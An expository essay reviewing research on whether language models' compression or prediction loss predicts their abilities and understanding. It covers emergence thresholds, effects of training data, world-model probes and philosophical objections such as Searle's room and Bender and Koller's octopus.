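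Outsiders often can't measure the base model either. Yuan and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's gpt-oss, Microsoft's Phi-4 and some Qwen3 models because the developers had released only the post-trained versions. A warning sign that depends on base models would work only if developers published those models' losses or shared them with a regulator.

### Compression inside the model

Lossy compression permanently discards some information to save space. An MP3 file, for example, leaves out sounds that people can't hear. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model does something similar during training, keeping what helps it predict text and discarding much of the rest. They measured this in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token.

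The researchers ran 10,000 web texts through each model and estimated the complexity and expressivity of its representations. Complexity is how much information the representations contain about the input, and expressivity is how much they contain about what comes next. To estimate complexity, the researchers measured how widely the representations spread out in different directions, first for all tokens together and then for each token separately. The more the spread narrows when the token is known, the more information the representations contain about it. The researchers estimated expressivity the same way, using the token that follows.

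One measure of how well the model compresses is its expressivity divided by its complexity. If its representations hold 0.30 units of information about the input (complexity) and 0.24 about what follows (expressivity), the ratio is 0.8. The ideal ratio is 1, which means everything the model keeps helps it predict.

Across 47 open models, this ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks. Complexity alone had a correlation of −0.38, and expressivity alone had almost none (0.08). Better models therefore tended to hold less irrelevant information. The ratio predicted scores on mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, but not on IFEval (0.07), which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit.

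Conklin and colleagues could predict scores better from how well a model's representations separate answers people preferred from answers they rejected than from how efficiently it compresses. This preference information correlated at 0.76 with the average score and 0.39 with IFEval. What a model keeps therefore seems to matter at least as much as its compression efficiency. But people often prefer an answer because it is correct, so separating preferred answers from rejected ones already takes some of the ability that the benchmarks test.

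In a companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, lead author Conklin says that post-training "changes the codec", meaning that the model begins to keep what helps it please people rather than what helps it continue text. The measurements partly support this. Post-training increased preference information in the Llama models and Gemma 3, but not consistently in earlier Gemma models, and it barely changed complexity.

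An internal measure of this kind may therefore work better than code length for post-trained models. However, a correlation of 0.52 is far weaker than the ones Huang and colleagues found, and calculating the measure requires access to the model's internals. It also doesn't capture the ability to follow instructions, which matters a great deal when people give AI systems real work.

### Scale, families and imperfect tests

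All of these studies compare models that also differ in scale. More computing power and data lower a model's loss and raise its scores, so loss and scores could be correlated even if neither affects the other. Zhang and colleagues found that after equal preparation, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in benchmark scores, and that this factor rose with the computing power used in training. If scale explains most of the correlation, forecasters could track computing power instead, and code length would add little. Separating the effect of scale from that of compression requires experiments that vary how models are trained.

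The number of models also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 19 general-purpose models in the 2024 study came from only nine series, and the four models in the first LLaMA series count as four separate points. CodeLlama, one of the coding specialists, is Llama 2 with further training on code. The 47 models in *Learning is Forgetting* came from six families. Related models tend to have similar compression and similar scores, so the usual significance tests, which assume independent data points, overstate the significance of the results.

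Benchmark scores are only a proxy for ability. Developers can legitimately include material that resembles the tests in the training text, and *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows that this distorts comparisons between models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings of the models as released was only 0.52, barely more than the 0.48 between prediction and benchmarks. The weak agreement may therefore be due as much to the benchmarks as to the prediction measure. But if benchmarks are unreliable, a high correlation with them is also weaker evidence that code length measures ability.

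Every test question in the 2024 study also fit within about 2,000 tokens, so the tests could not measure whether a model can carry out a long project. Huang and colleagues add that their result may apply only to well-trained models that already have the abilities being tested. If so, the result does not show that compression can warn of abilities that no model has yet.

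## When does lower prediction loss fail to bring more ability?

Public language models differ in size, training data, design and post-training at once, so comparing them can't show which difference causes loss and ability to be related. Researchers who train their own models can change one factor and hold the others fixed. In their experiments, loss predicts ability very well among models trained on the same data, but when the data or certain training settings differ, the model with the lower loss can be less able.

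### Same data, same loss, similar answers

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to test questions across more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model from different points in its training). Changing one part of the training at a time showed that model size, context length (how much text the model can use at once) and optimiser settings had almost no effect on the relation between the two losses. The tokenizer and the architecture had little effect. The result for architecture is surprising, because the paper compared Llama, a transformer that can look back at every earlier token, with Mamba, which keeps a running summary of fixed size.

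The table shows models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens of training. The general-text figures are averages over five collections, and the answer figures are averages over five tests. All figures are in nats per token.

| Training data | Llama, general text | Llama, answers | Mamba, general text | Mamba, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.58 | 4.04 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
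| C4 (general web pages) | 3.58 | 4.78 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part (mixed sources) | 3.41 | 4.68 | 3.41 | 4.70 |

Within each row, the two designs have similar results. The largest gap is in the first row, where Llama predicts general text slightly better than Mamba but predicts the answers slightly worse.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested whether a model's ability depends on how it reached a given loss. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on text from a single collection, Dolma-3. Some models went through fresh text once, some repeated the same text for up to 64 passes, and others also trained on paraphrases written by another language model. When they plotted benchmark results against loss on unseen text, all the runs fell on one curve. They conclude that once we know a model's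 loss, knowing its training settings doesn't help us predict its ability.

The measurements don't support so strong a conclusion. Models this small score close to zero or chance on GSM8K, TriviaQA and HumanEval, so Qin and colleagues measured how many bits the models needed to encode the correct answers. They used accuracy only for five easier tests, whose scores they averaged. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used only the loss on answers, and one of their Mamba models followed the expected curve on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but never beat random guessing. So models with equal loss have similar probabilities of producing the right answer, but on the harder tests those probabilities were too low to be useful.

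### Why different data break the link

The C4 and FineWeb-Edu Llama models both have a general loss of 3.58, but their losses on the correct answers differ by 0.74 nats per token, so the C4 model gave those answers less than half as much probability per token as the FineWeb-Edu model did. The Pile model had the lowest general loss of the three but still predicted the answers much worse than the FineWeb-Edu model did.

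Lower loss can fail to bring more ability because loss is an average, and models can reach the same average in different ways. Suppose the test text is half textbooks and half gossip columns. A model with a loss of 2 nats per token on the textbooks and 4 on the gossip averages 3, and so does a model with the figures reversed, but only the first is likely to do well in an exam. Models trained on the same data probably learn its regularities in much the same order, common ones before rare ones, so the same average usually reflects the same knowledge. Training on different data changes the order, so models with the same average can then differ in what they know.

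Most of the FineWeb-Edu model's advantage came from MMLU, the collection of exam questions, where its loss on the answers was 2.24 versus 5.33 for the C4 model. On HellaSwag, a test of predicting how an everyday scene continues, the C4 model had a slightly lower loss (2.95 versus 3.02). Models of this size can probably answer few of the exam questions correctly, so much of the MMLU gap may come from familiarity with how exam questions look.

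The choice of text for measuring loss can even reverse a comparison between models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models did better than C4 models with the same loss on C4 text, but worse than C4 models with the same loss on program code. A likely reason is that RedPajama includes code and C4 has very little, so a C4 model has to be stronger overall to predict code equally well. Anyone who compares models from different developers has this problem, because developers choose their own training data and rarely publish it.

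### When the better model has the higher loss

Weight decay is a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. Developers usually set it to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different weight decay values. They then fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on examples of a particular task, with tasks including mathematical, medical and scientific reasoning. In four of five groups of models, the value that gave the best results after fine-tuning was higher than the value that gave the lowest loss before it, and in the fifth group the two were the same.

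The clearest case is a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained on 140 tokens per parameter. Its loss was 2.609 with the default weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3, and 2.706 with 1.0. After fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks, the two versions with higher loss did noticeably better than the default.

Han and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay makes a model easier to adapt. In their models, it reduced overfitting to the training text and made it easier for a simple classifier to identify a text's topic or sentiment from the internal representations. Models with lower loss still tended to get better results overall. For very large models with long training, they add, the benefit of a much lower loss may outweigh the gain in adaptability from stronger weight decay.

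Lower loss can also fail to bring more ability when models differ in shape. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) compared two models of 3 billion parameters trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The deep model had four times as many layers as the wide one, but its layers were half as wide. The wide model reached a lower training loss, yet its average score on 14 benchmarks was almost identical to the deep model's (52.2 against 52.3). The deep model did better on MMLU (52.9% against 51.5%) and on GSM8K's mathematics problems, which take several steps (38.1% against 35.3%). The wide model did better on HellaSwag and on LAMBADA, which closely resembles the models' training because it asks for the last word of a passage.

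However, the two models used different learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment during training. At the wide model's learning rate, the deep model averaged only 49.4 and solved 31.1% of GSM8K problems. Its reasoning advantage therefore depends on tuning, and the experiment is only modest evidence about depth itself. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied depth and width and found no effect. But most of their models were much smaller, and a difference of three percentage points in accuracy might not show up in the loss on the answers.

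Training a model for longer can lower its loss but make it less useful, at least in chemistry. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models to fill in missing symbols in molecules written as text, then used them to predict chemical properties. They trained one model of 4.9 million parameters on four passes through its data, and its loss fell throughout. At regular intervals, they fitted a simple linear predictor to the model's internal representations for each of 36 tasks. On 26 of them, predictions tended to get worse as the loss fell. When they fine-tuned the whole model instead, results levelled off early. Larger models, up to 204 million parameters, generally had both lower loss and better predictions, so lower loss was a more reliable sign of better predictions when it came from a larger model than when it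 came from longer training.

### Falling loss, flat scores

In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) tested two older families of open models, OPT and Pythia, on 250 questions of each kind. From the smallest OPT model (125 million parameters) to the largest tested (30 billion), loss on MMLU mathematics questions fell by 31%, from about 3.1 to 2.1, but accuracy stayed between 19.2% and 20.4%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. On arithmetic, loss fell similarly, while accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%.

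A model can lower its loss on a multiple-choice test merely by learning what an answer looks like. Its loss is 3.1 nats if it gives the correct letter a probability of 4.5%, and 2.1 nats if it gives it 12%. A model that knew only that the answer had to be A, B, C or D, and gave each letter 25%, would reduce its loss to 1.4 nats without solving any of the problems.

The flat scores that Marín calls a ceiling are a limit of the particular models tested. The tests date from January 2024, and Marín notes that newer models are considerably more complex. Chen and Wei's deep model had a tenth as many parameters as the largest OPT model and scored 52.9% on MMLU overall.

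Task scores often don't improve predictably as prediction loss falls. Lourie and colleagues checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 (39%) did. On the other 28, scores got worse as models improved at prediction, changed direction, jumped late, fluctuated too much to show a clear line, or had no trend.

Scores that fluctuate or jump late can still rise a great deal, so this doesn't mean that better prediction fails to help on 61% of tasks. The trend can also depend on the details of the test. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study but rose smoothly in another, which offered more answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar to reveal it. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects,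 so other tests and models could give a figure quite different from 39%. Even so, a forecaster can't assume that a particular ability will improve smoothly as loss falls.

### Abilities that appear below a threshold

Late jumps had attracted attention well before these experiments. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from smaller models. But model size soon proved a poor measure, because smaller models with more or better training data outperformed larger ones. LLaMA-13B, for instance, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth as many parameters.

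In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed using loss instead of model size. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, testing them about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of 12 tests, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and GSM8K in both languages), all three models performed no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to improve.

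The three models differed in size but had about the same scores at any given loss. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and on up to 500 billion tokens, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four harder tests. Those scores alone would have given no sign that improvement was coming.

The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this tokenizer. Training data can change how loss relates to test performance, so another developer's models might start to improve at a different loss.

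### Do the jumps come from the scoring?

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that sudden jumps reflect how researchers score the tests. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the answer counts only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves 0.1% of such problems. At 70% per step it solves 3%, at 80% it solves 11%, and at 90% it solves 35%. The score barely rises at first and then climbs steeply, even if accuracy on each step improves steadily.

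*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2024) supports this view, reporting that small models improve consistently in ways that conventional tests miss. For example, one model might solve a problem once in a thousand attempts and another once in a hundred. If each gets a single attempt, both will probably score zero, even though the second is ten times as likely to solve it.

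Du and colleagues checked this explanation on MMLU and C-Eval by replacing right-or-wrong scoring with two gradual measures. The average probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold, and then rose. The other measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but a model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less overconfident, without learning any answers. On questions with four options, a model that is completely confident in a random option averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75.

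*U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) sorts questions by difficulty and offers another explanation. As models grew, scores on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again, while scores on hard questions fell before they rose. At first, the opposite trends cancelled each other out, so the overall score looked flat, but it rose sharply once scores on the easy questions began to rise again.

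All-or-nothing scoring probably accounts for much of the jump on tests like GSM8K, where one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. Du and colleagues didn't rule this out, because they applied their gradual measures only to multiple-choice tests. Scoring is a much weaker explanation for the jump on MMLU, where the model makes a single choice and its probability for the correct option was also flat before the jump.

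### What a smooth curve can't tell a forecaster

Suppose the loss of a developer's models falls from 2.4 to 2.1 over two years. If the models behave like those of Du and colleagues, their exam scores will stay at chance until loss drops below 2.2, and then start to rise. The loss curve alone doesn't reveal this threshold. Once someone has seen one model pass it, they can use loss to estimate when the next model trained on the same data will do so. But for an ability that no model has shown yet, nobody knows where the threshold is, or whether there is one.

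Tracking the probability a model gives to correct answers can sometimes show earlier that an ability is coming. Qin and colleagues used this method to measure steady improvement on GSM8K long before their models could solve the problems. But the method can miss a coming ability, since on MMLU the probability of the correct option didn't rise any earlier than accuracy did. It can also wrongly suggest that an ability is coming. The OPT models' loss on the mathematics answers fell by almost a third, but their accuracy didn't improve. The method also works only for tasks with known answers.

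The weight decay results suggest that two models with nearly the same loss can differ noticeably after fine-tuning. If so, some of what a model will be able to do depends on how well it responds to later training, which loss at the end of pretraining doesn't measure.

### From small models to frontier models

Most of the language models trained for these experiments had at most 4 billion parameters, although Du and colleagues' largest had 32 billion. Qin and colleagues' largest was less than 1% of the size of Chinchilla, a 2022 model.

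*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) used models of 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. The predictions worked only after very thorough tuning. Testing 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size showed no usable trend, testing 64 showed a rough one, and only testing 256 showed an accurate one.

Tuning matters so much because small models are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. So when one design seems better than another in a small experiment, the researchers may have tuned it better, as may have happened with Chen and Wei's deep and wide models. Even with good tuning, small errors grow when researchers extrapolate to much larger models. The 2026 paper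 therefore recommends using small experiments to understand how a design behaves as it grows, and being cautious about exact forecasts.

The effect of training data is the finding most likely to hold for frontier models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues saw it consistently across the sizes they tested, and average loss can hide differences in knowledge at any size. The weight decay result is less certain, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. Frontier models also go through extensive post-training, which can make a model more useful while worsening its loss. To test the link directly, a developer would have to train several very large models that differ in only one respect and publish their losses and scores, which would be expensive and reveal commercial secrets. For now, comparisons of loss are most reliable between models that share training data, but developers usually change the data from one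 generation to the next.

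## Do compression gains reflect shallow statistics or deeper structure?

The standard objection to treating compression as a sign of intelligence is that most of the savings come from surface statistics, such as letter frequencies, stock phrases and words that often occur together. Code length reflects the total savings, whatever their source, so a model's score could keep improving without the model understanding any more of what the text describes.

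### The culprit takes three bits

Suppose a good model needs 800 bits to encode the page of a detective novel that names the culprit. With eight equally likely suspects, the name takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A model that has worked out the answer saves all 3 bits, which is less than 0.4% of the page. A model that gets slightly better at predicting spelling and punctuation, saving 0.02 bits per word, saves the same amount on a page of about 150 words. Over a 300-page novel at 800 bits per page, the deduction saves 3 bits out of 240,000.

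Shallow clues further reduce the number of bits that deduction saves. A model might have learned from other novels that the culprit is rarely the first suspect and often has a perfect alibi. If this alone raises the probability of the right name to one half, encoding the name takes 1 bit, so working out the answer from the evidence saves only that bit.

The example undercounts the benefits of understanding, because a model that has identified the culprit can also better predict the confession, the detective's explanation and the other characters' reactions. But even if this saved 100 bits, the saving would be 0.04% of the novel.

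*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) reports an experiment with the same structure. Each sequence had 64 tokens, most of them background, and the last six posed a puzzle about whether two symbols belonged to the same group. One dataset had a regular background but a solvable puzzle in only 10% of sequences, while the other had a less regular background and a solvable puzzle in 95%. Li trained a small transformer on each. The model trained on the more regular background had the lower loss in all three runs. But in two of the three, the other model's internal representations were more useful for solving the puzzle after Li changed the background.

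Li chose the datasets to produce this reversal, so the experiment shows that it can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The experiment also compares the models' losses with each model tested on its own data, and the result could have been different on a shared test text.

### Are the last bits the deep ones?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, uses a detective story to argue that predicting text well takes more than shallow statistics. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes his 2019 version, in which a model that can predict the culprit's name "must have figured out" the crime from the evidence. He has also called text a "projection of the world", meaning that people's words depend on facts about the world, so a model that predicts the words well enough has to learn those facts.

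Gwern Branwen developed this argument in a 2020 essay on scaling up neural networks. A model first learns which letters are common, then words, then grammar. Each of these patterns can save only a limited number of bits. Once a model has learned them, it can improve only by learning facts, logic and what people are likely to want or believe. A tiny improvement late in training could therefore reflect much more understanding than a huge one early on.

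This is a good reason not to dismiss a compression gain because it is small. But the claim that late gains must be deep depends on shallow patterns running out first, and there are a great many of them, including the spelling of rare surnames, the standard wording of contracts and the habits of individual authors.

Text also contains a huge number of isolated facts. Pan and colleagues analysed an idealised source of text that combines a syntax of fixed size with a growing stock of facts, some far more common than others. In their analysis, the excess code length due to syntax shrinks roughly as 1/N, where N is the amount of training data. The excess due to facts shrinks more slowly, roughly as 1/N^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1 and depends on how the facts are distributed. If α is 0.5, 100 times as much data divides the syntax term by 100 but the facts term by only 10. Late in training,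 nearly all the remaining improvement therefore comes from facts.

Their experiments fit this account. At first, loss fell on facts of every frequency, which they interpret as the model learning syntax. Only later did the model do better on common facts than on rare ones. Each model also had a frequency below which it failed to learn facts, even those it had encountered many times, and made up answers instead.

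So the last bits a model saves could come from learning trivia, such as the birthplaces of minor footballers. But Pan and colleagues' source contains no reasoning problems, so we can't use their analysis to work out how much of a real model's late improvement comes from reasoning and how much from memorised facts.

Finzi and colleagues give better evidence that late compression gains can reflect deeper structure. They point out that the author of a detective story can choose the culprit first and then invent the clues, while a reader has to infer the culprit from the clues. Predicting a text can therefore take skills that writing it didn't.

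They tested this with sequences in which a table of probabilities determined which of eight symbols came next. The model received part of the table and then the sequence. The program that generated the data looked up each probability, but the model had to estimate the hidden ones from the symbols so far. It first learned to use the visible part of the table and guess roughly at the rest, and only later learned to infer the hidden probabilities. Its final loss matched the theoretical value for doing both. The late improvement came from a method of inference that the generating program didn't contain.

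In another experiment, the missing information was much harder to recover. Finzi and colleagues used a cellular automaton, a row of on-or-off cells that all update at each step according to a fixed rule. They chose Rule 30, which produces patterns that look random, and hid some of the starting cells. The computing power needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. Some deep regularities therefore take too much computing power to learn, and a model with limited resources may do better by memorising more facts instead.

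Late gains can therefore reflect deeper structure, but they don't have to, and we can't tell from the total code length whether they do. Measuring the loss on the culprit's name alone would be more informative. A tester could also change the clues so that they point to someone else and check whether the model's prediction changes too. But both tests involve choosing in advance which words require understanding, which makes them much more like an ordinary benchmark.

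### What a limit on size can answer

Some philosophers argue that even perfect prediction would not amount to understanding. In John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. The answers are fluent, but Searle argues that the person doesn't understand them, and that a computer running a program wouldn't either.

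In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass as human by looking up each reply, without thinking about anything.

Block's table would be too large to build. At about 1 bit per character, there are roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible English texts of 1,000 characters, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine that converses this well has to use regularities shared by many conversations. Block's point still holds as a logical claim about whether behaviour *defines* intelligence, but it is a weak reason to doubt a real system.

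Real models fall between Block's table and a compact theory. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text of 1.4 trillion tokens takes up several terabytes, so the model can't have stored all the text word for word. But 140 gigabytes can hold an enormous number of memorised facts and phrases, and because published loss figures leave out the model's size, there is no penalty for adding parameters to hold more.

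Searle's Chinese room argument applies to a short rulebook as much as a long one, so limiting the rulebook's size doesn't answer it. But the argument matters less if we only want compression progress as a warning sign of general intelligence. If general intelligence is the ability to learn and succeed at a wide range of tasks, a room that could do this would have it, whether or not anything inside understood Chinese.

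Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) asked how words get their meaning. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns to predict their messages. It eventually cuts the cable and impersonates one islander to the other. It manages small talk, but when the islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never encountered a stick or a bear.

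Making the octopus's brain smaller would not give it any experience of bears. But it still fails at prediction, because a real islander would have replied differently. A prediction score could detect this if the test contained enough emergencies, but they are rare in ordinary messages, so the failure would hardly change the average score. Many current models also train on images, which weakens the comparison with an octopus that receives only text.

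The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of the web in a 2023 essay. A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail, and Chiang argued that a model does the same with text and fills the gaps with plausible paraphrase. But he agreed that the best way to compress a file full of sums is to learn arithmetic. A table of all sums of two five-digit numbers needs 8.1 billion entries, while a program for adding with carrying is very short, so a size limit favours a model that has learned the rule.

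As evidence that models hadn't learned arithmetic, Chiang cited GPT-3's accuracy of only about 10% on five-digit sums. Later models do such sums reliably, and the OpenAI and Anthropic systems that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 clearly did more than paraphrase the web. However, those systems had extensive post-training, so their success doesn't show that compressing text was enough to produce the ability.

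### Kepler and the stenographer

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, use astronomy to explain why compression and understanding often go together but are not the same. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three short laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by abbreviating recurring terms. Both versions save space, but only Kepler's laws let us predict where Venus will be next month.

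For Queloz and Beckmann, understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts are related. Such a model makes the subject easier to predict, and we don't need to store separately what we can predict. Understanding therefore makes compression possible, and they call compression its "representational shadow". Inferring understanding from compression is unsafe, however, because the same data can contain several kinds of regularity. Kepler used regularities in the motion of the planets, while the stenographer used regularities in Brahe's notation.

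A program can make a zip file without understanding its contents. Queloz and Beckmann answer this objection by arguing that even such a program is sensitive to some structure, namely repeated strings and common symbols. We should therefore ask which structure a compressor uses and how deep it is. A model that has learned English grammar has learned something much deeper than word frequencies, though grammar is still a fact about language and not about the things people describe.

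They also discuss a case from logic in which more compression makes things harder to understand. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and "if" using a single operator, ↑, which means "not both". This shortens the list of basic operators but lengthens the formulas, so that "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B). Discovering that one operator is enough taught logicians something about logic, but the longer formulas are a nuisance for anyone who just wants to reason, so the value of a compression depends on what we want to do with it.

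In 2018, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld defended the opposing view that understanding is compression. As Queloz and Beckmann summarise it, a person understands something to the extent that they can generate useful information about it from a shorter description. The stenographer looks like a counterexample, since the shorthand contains everything in the catalogue and is shorter. Wilkenfeld's best reply is probably that the information has to be useful. Kepler's laws meet that condition because they generate positions that nobody has recorded, which the shorthand doesn't do.

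With that answer, the two views are closer than they first appear. Under both, we judge a compression partly by what else it lets someone do, so we can't measure understanding by the size of one file. Rewriting the data would be a better test. If someone copied Brahe's catalogue into a new notation, the stenographer's abbreviations would become useless, but Kepler's laws would work as well as before once someone translated the numbers.

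Queloz and Beckmann suggest several other signs of understanding, including success on unusually hard cases, sensible answers to "what if" questions and errors that follow a pattern. They also warn against expecting machines to understand things as elegantly as Newton did. People prefer short principles partly because they have to remember them, teach them and show others that they can be trusted. A system trained only for accuracy doesn't have to do these things, so it may understand a subject through a model too complicated for anyone to follow.

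### What researchers find inside models

A more direct approach is to look for a world model, an internal representation of the things the data describe. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it a board. The model learned more than which moves tend to follow each other. The researchers could work out the positions of the pieces from its internal representations, and when they altered those representations, its predicted moves changed accordingly.

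Finzi and colleagues found similar evidence in chess. They trained some models on game records that listed the moves before the final board, and others on the same games with the board first. Working out the moves from the final board is harder, and the board-first models ended with a higher loss. But after further training, they were better at judging which side was ahead and equally good at chess puzzles. The harder task had probably forced them to learn more about the board. With little computing power, the models learned similar amounts of structure from both orders, probably because they had learned only surface statistics.

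Other models predict well even though their representation of the world is badly flawed. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* gives the example of transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan.

The models in that 2024 paper planned routes well, but the street map implied by their routes looked little like the real one. Their route planning broke down when they had to take detours. A score based on ordinary routes would not have revealed the problem.

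Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model trained to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns the laws Newton used to explain them. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it could accurately predict planets' paths, even in solar systems it had not encountered. They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet. If it had already learned something like Newton's laws, these examples should have been enough, but its predicted forces were poor. The formula that best fitted them made no physical sense and changed depending on which part of the data the researchers used.

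They applied the same method to Othello and found that models adapting to a new task tended to treat two positions as alike if the same moves were legal in both, even if the boards differed. This doesn't contradict the earlier Othello result, because a model can contain information about the whole board without relying on it when it learns something new.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. To the untrained model, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones, and it never fully learned which were close together. Gravity depends on distance, so it had little chance of finding the law. Liu and colleagues made three changes:

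- They gave the model coordinates as ordinary numbers.
- They added small errors to the positions during training, so that the model learned to cope with its own mistakes.
- They limited how many earlier positions it could use.

With the first two changes and a long history of positions, the model fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, as Kepler would have done. When it could use only the most recent positions, it represented the forces, as in Newton's theory.

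So a transformer can learn the deeper law, but it can also predict orbits accurately without it. Both methods predict where a planet goes next, and the difference matters only for other tasks, such as calculating forces. Liu and colleagues chose the short history because they knew they were looking for Newton's law, which needs only the recent past. Researchers can't choose the history length this way when the law is still unknown.

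All these models were trained on a single narrow subject. Training on a wider range of data might favour deeper laws because, as Queloz and Beckmann note, Newton's laws shorten the description of moons, comets, tides and falling objects as well as planets. Kepler's laws help only with orbits. This is a plausible reason to expect large general models to learn deeper laws, but the experiments with orbits don't test it.

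### Human and machine concepts

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared the concepts of more than 40 language models with those of people. The researchers took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They grouped the items by their closeness in each model's internal representations, then measured agreement with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At their best layer, the models averaged about 0.55.

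The models did much worse at reproducing which items people find typical, such as judging a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. For most models, the correlation between human ratings and the closeness of an item to its category name was below 0.2. But closeness is a crude test of knowledge, and a model that does poorly on it may still answer correctly when asked which bird is more typical.

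Some of the oldest and simplest methods formed categories about as well as modern models. Word2Vec, for example, learns only from which words appear near each other. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Word co-occurrence alone is enough to recover much of how people categorize the world, so shallow statistics are hard to separate from meaning. The results also suggest that broad categories don't depend on the last small gains in compression. OLMo-7B reached about 80% of its final agreement with the human categories in the first tenth of its training.

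Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do and so lose nuance. "Compression" here means sorting items into compact groups, not shortening text. Their score combines the number of bits needed to identify an item's group with how widely the items in each group are spread. Groups derived from the models scored better than human categories, partly because the algorithm that formed the models' groups works by minimising spread, which people never tried to do. The score had no clear relation to results on the MMLU exam questions. Conklin and colleagues similarly found that what information a model keeps matters at least as much as how efficiently it compresses.

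### Measuring structure separately from noise

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which counts only the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. It builds on the two-part code, which counts the model as well as the encoded data. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

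where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the expected number of bits it needs to encode the data X. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this learner.

The time limit matters because some data look random only to a learner that can't do enough computation. For example, the output of a good pseudorandom generator has low Kolmogorov complexity, but a realistic learner finds nothing in it to learn. Finzi and colleagues prove that such data have almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy.

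Nobody can search through all programs, so they estimate epiplexity from the way a neural network's loss falls during training. The simpler of their two methods adds up the difference between the loss at each point and the final loss. The table gives invented examples, with average loss in bits per token over four successive blocks of a million tokens:

| Data | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Estimated epiplexity |
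|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices among 16 symbols | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| One phrase repeated | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 million bits |
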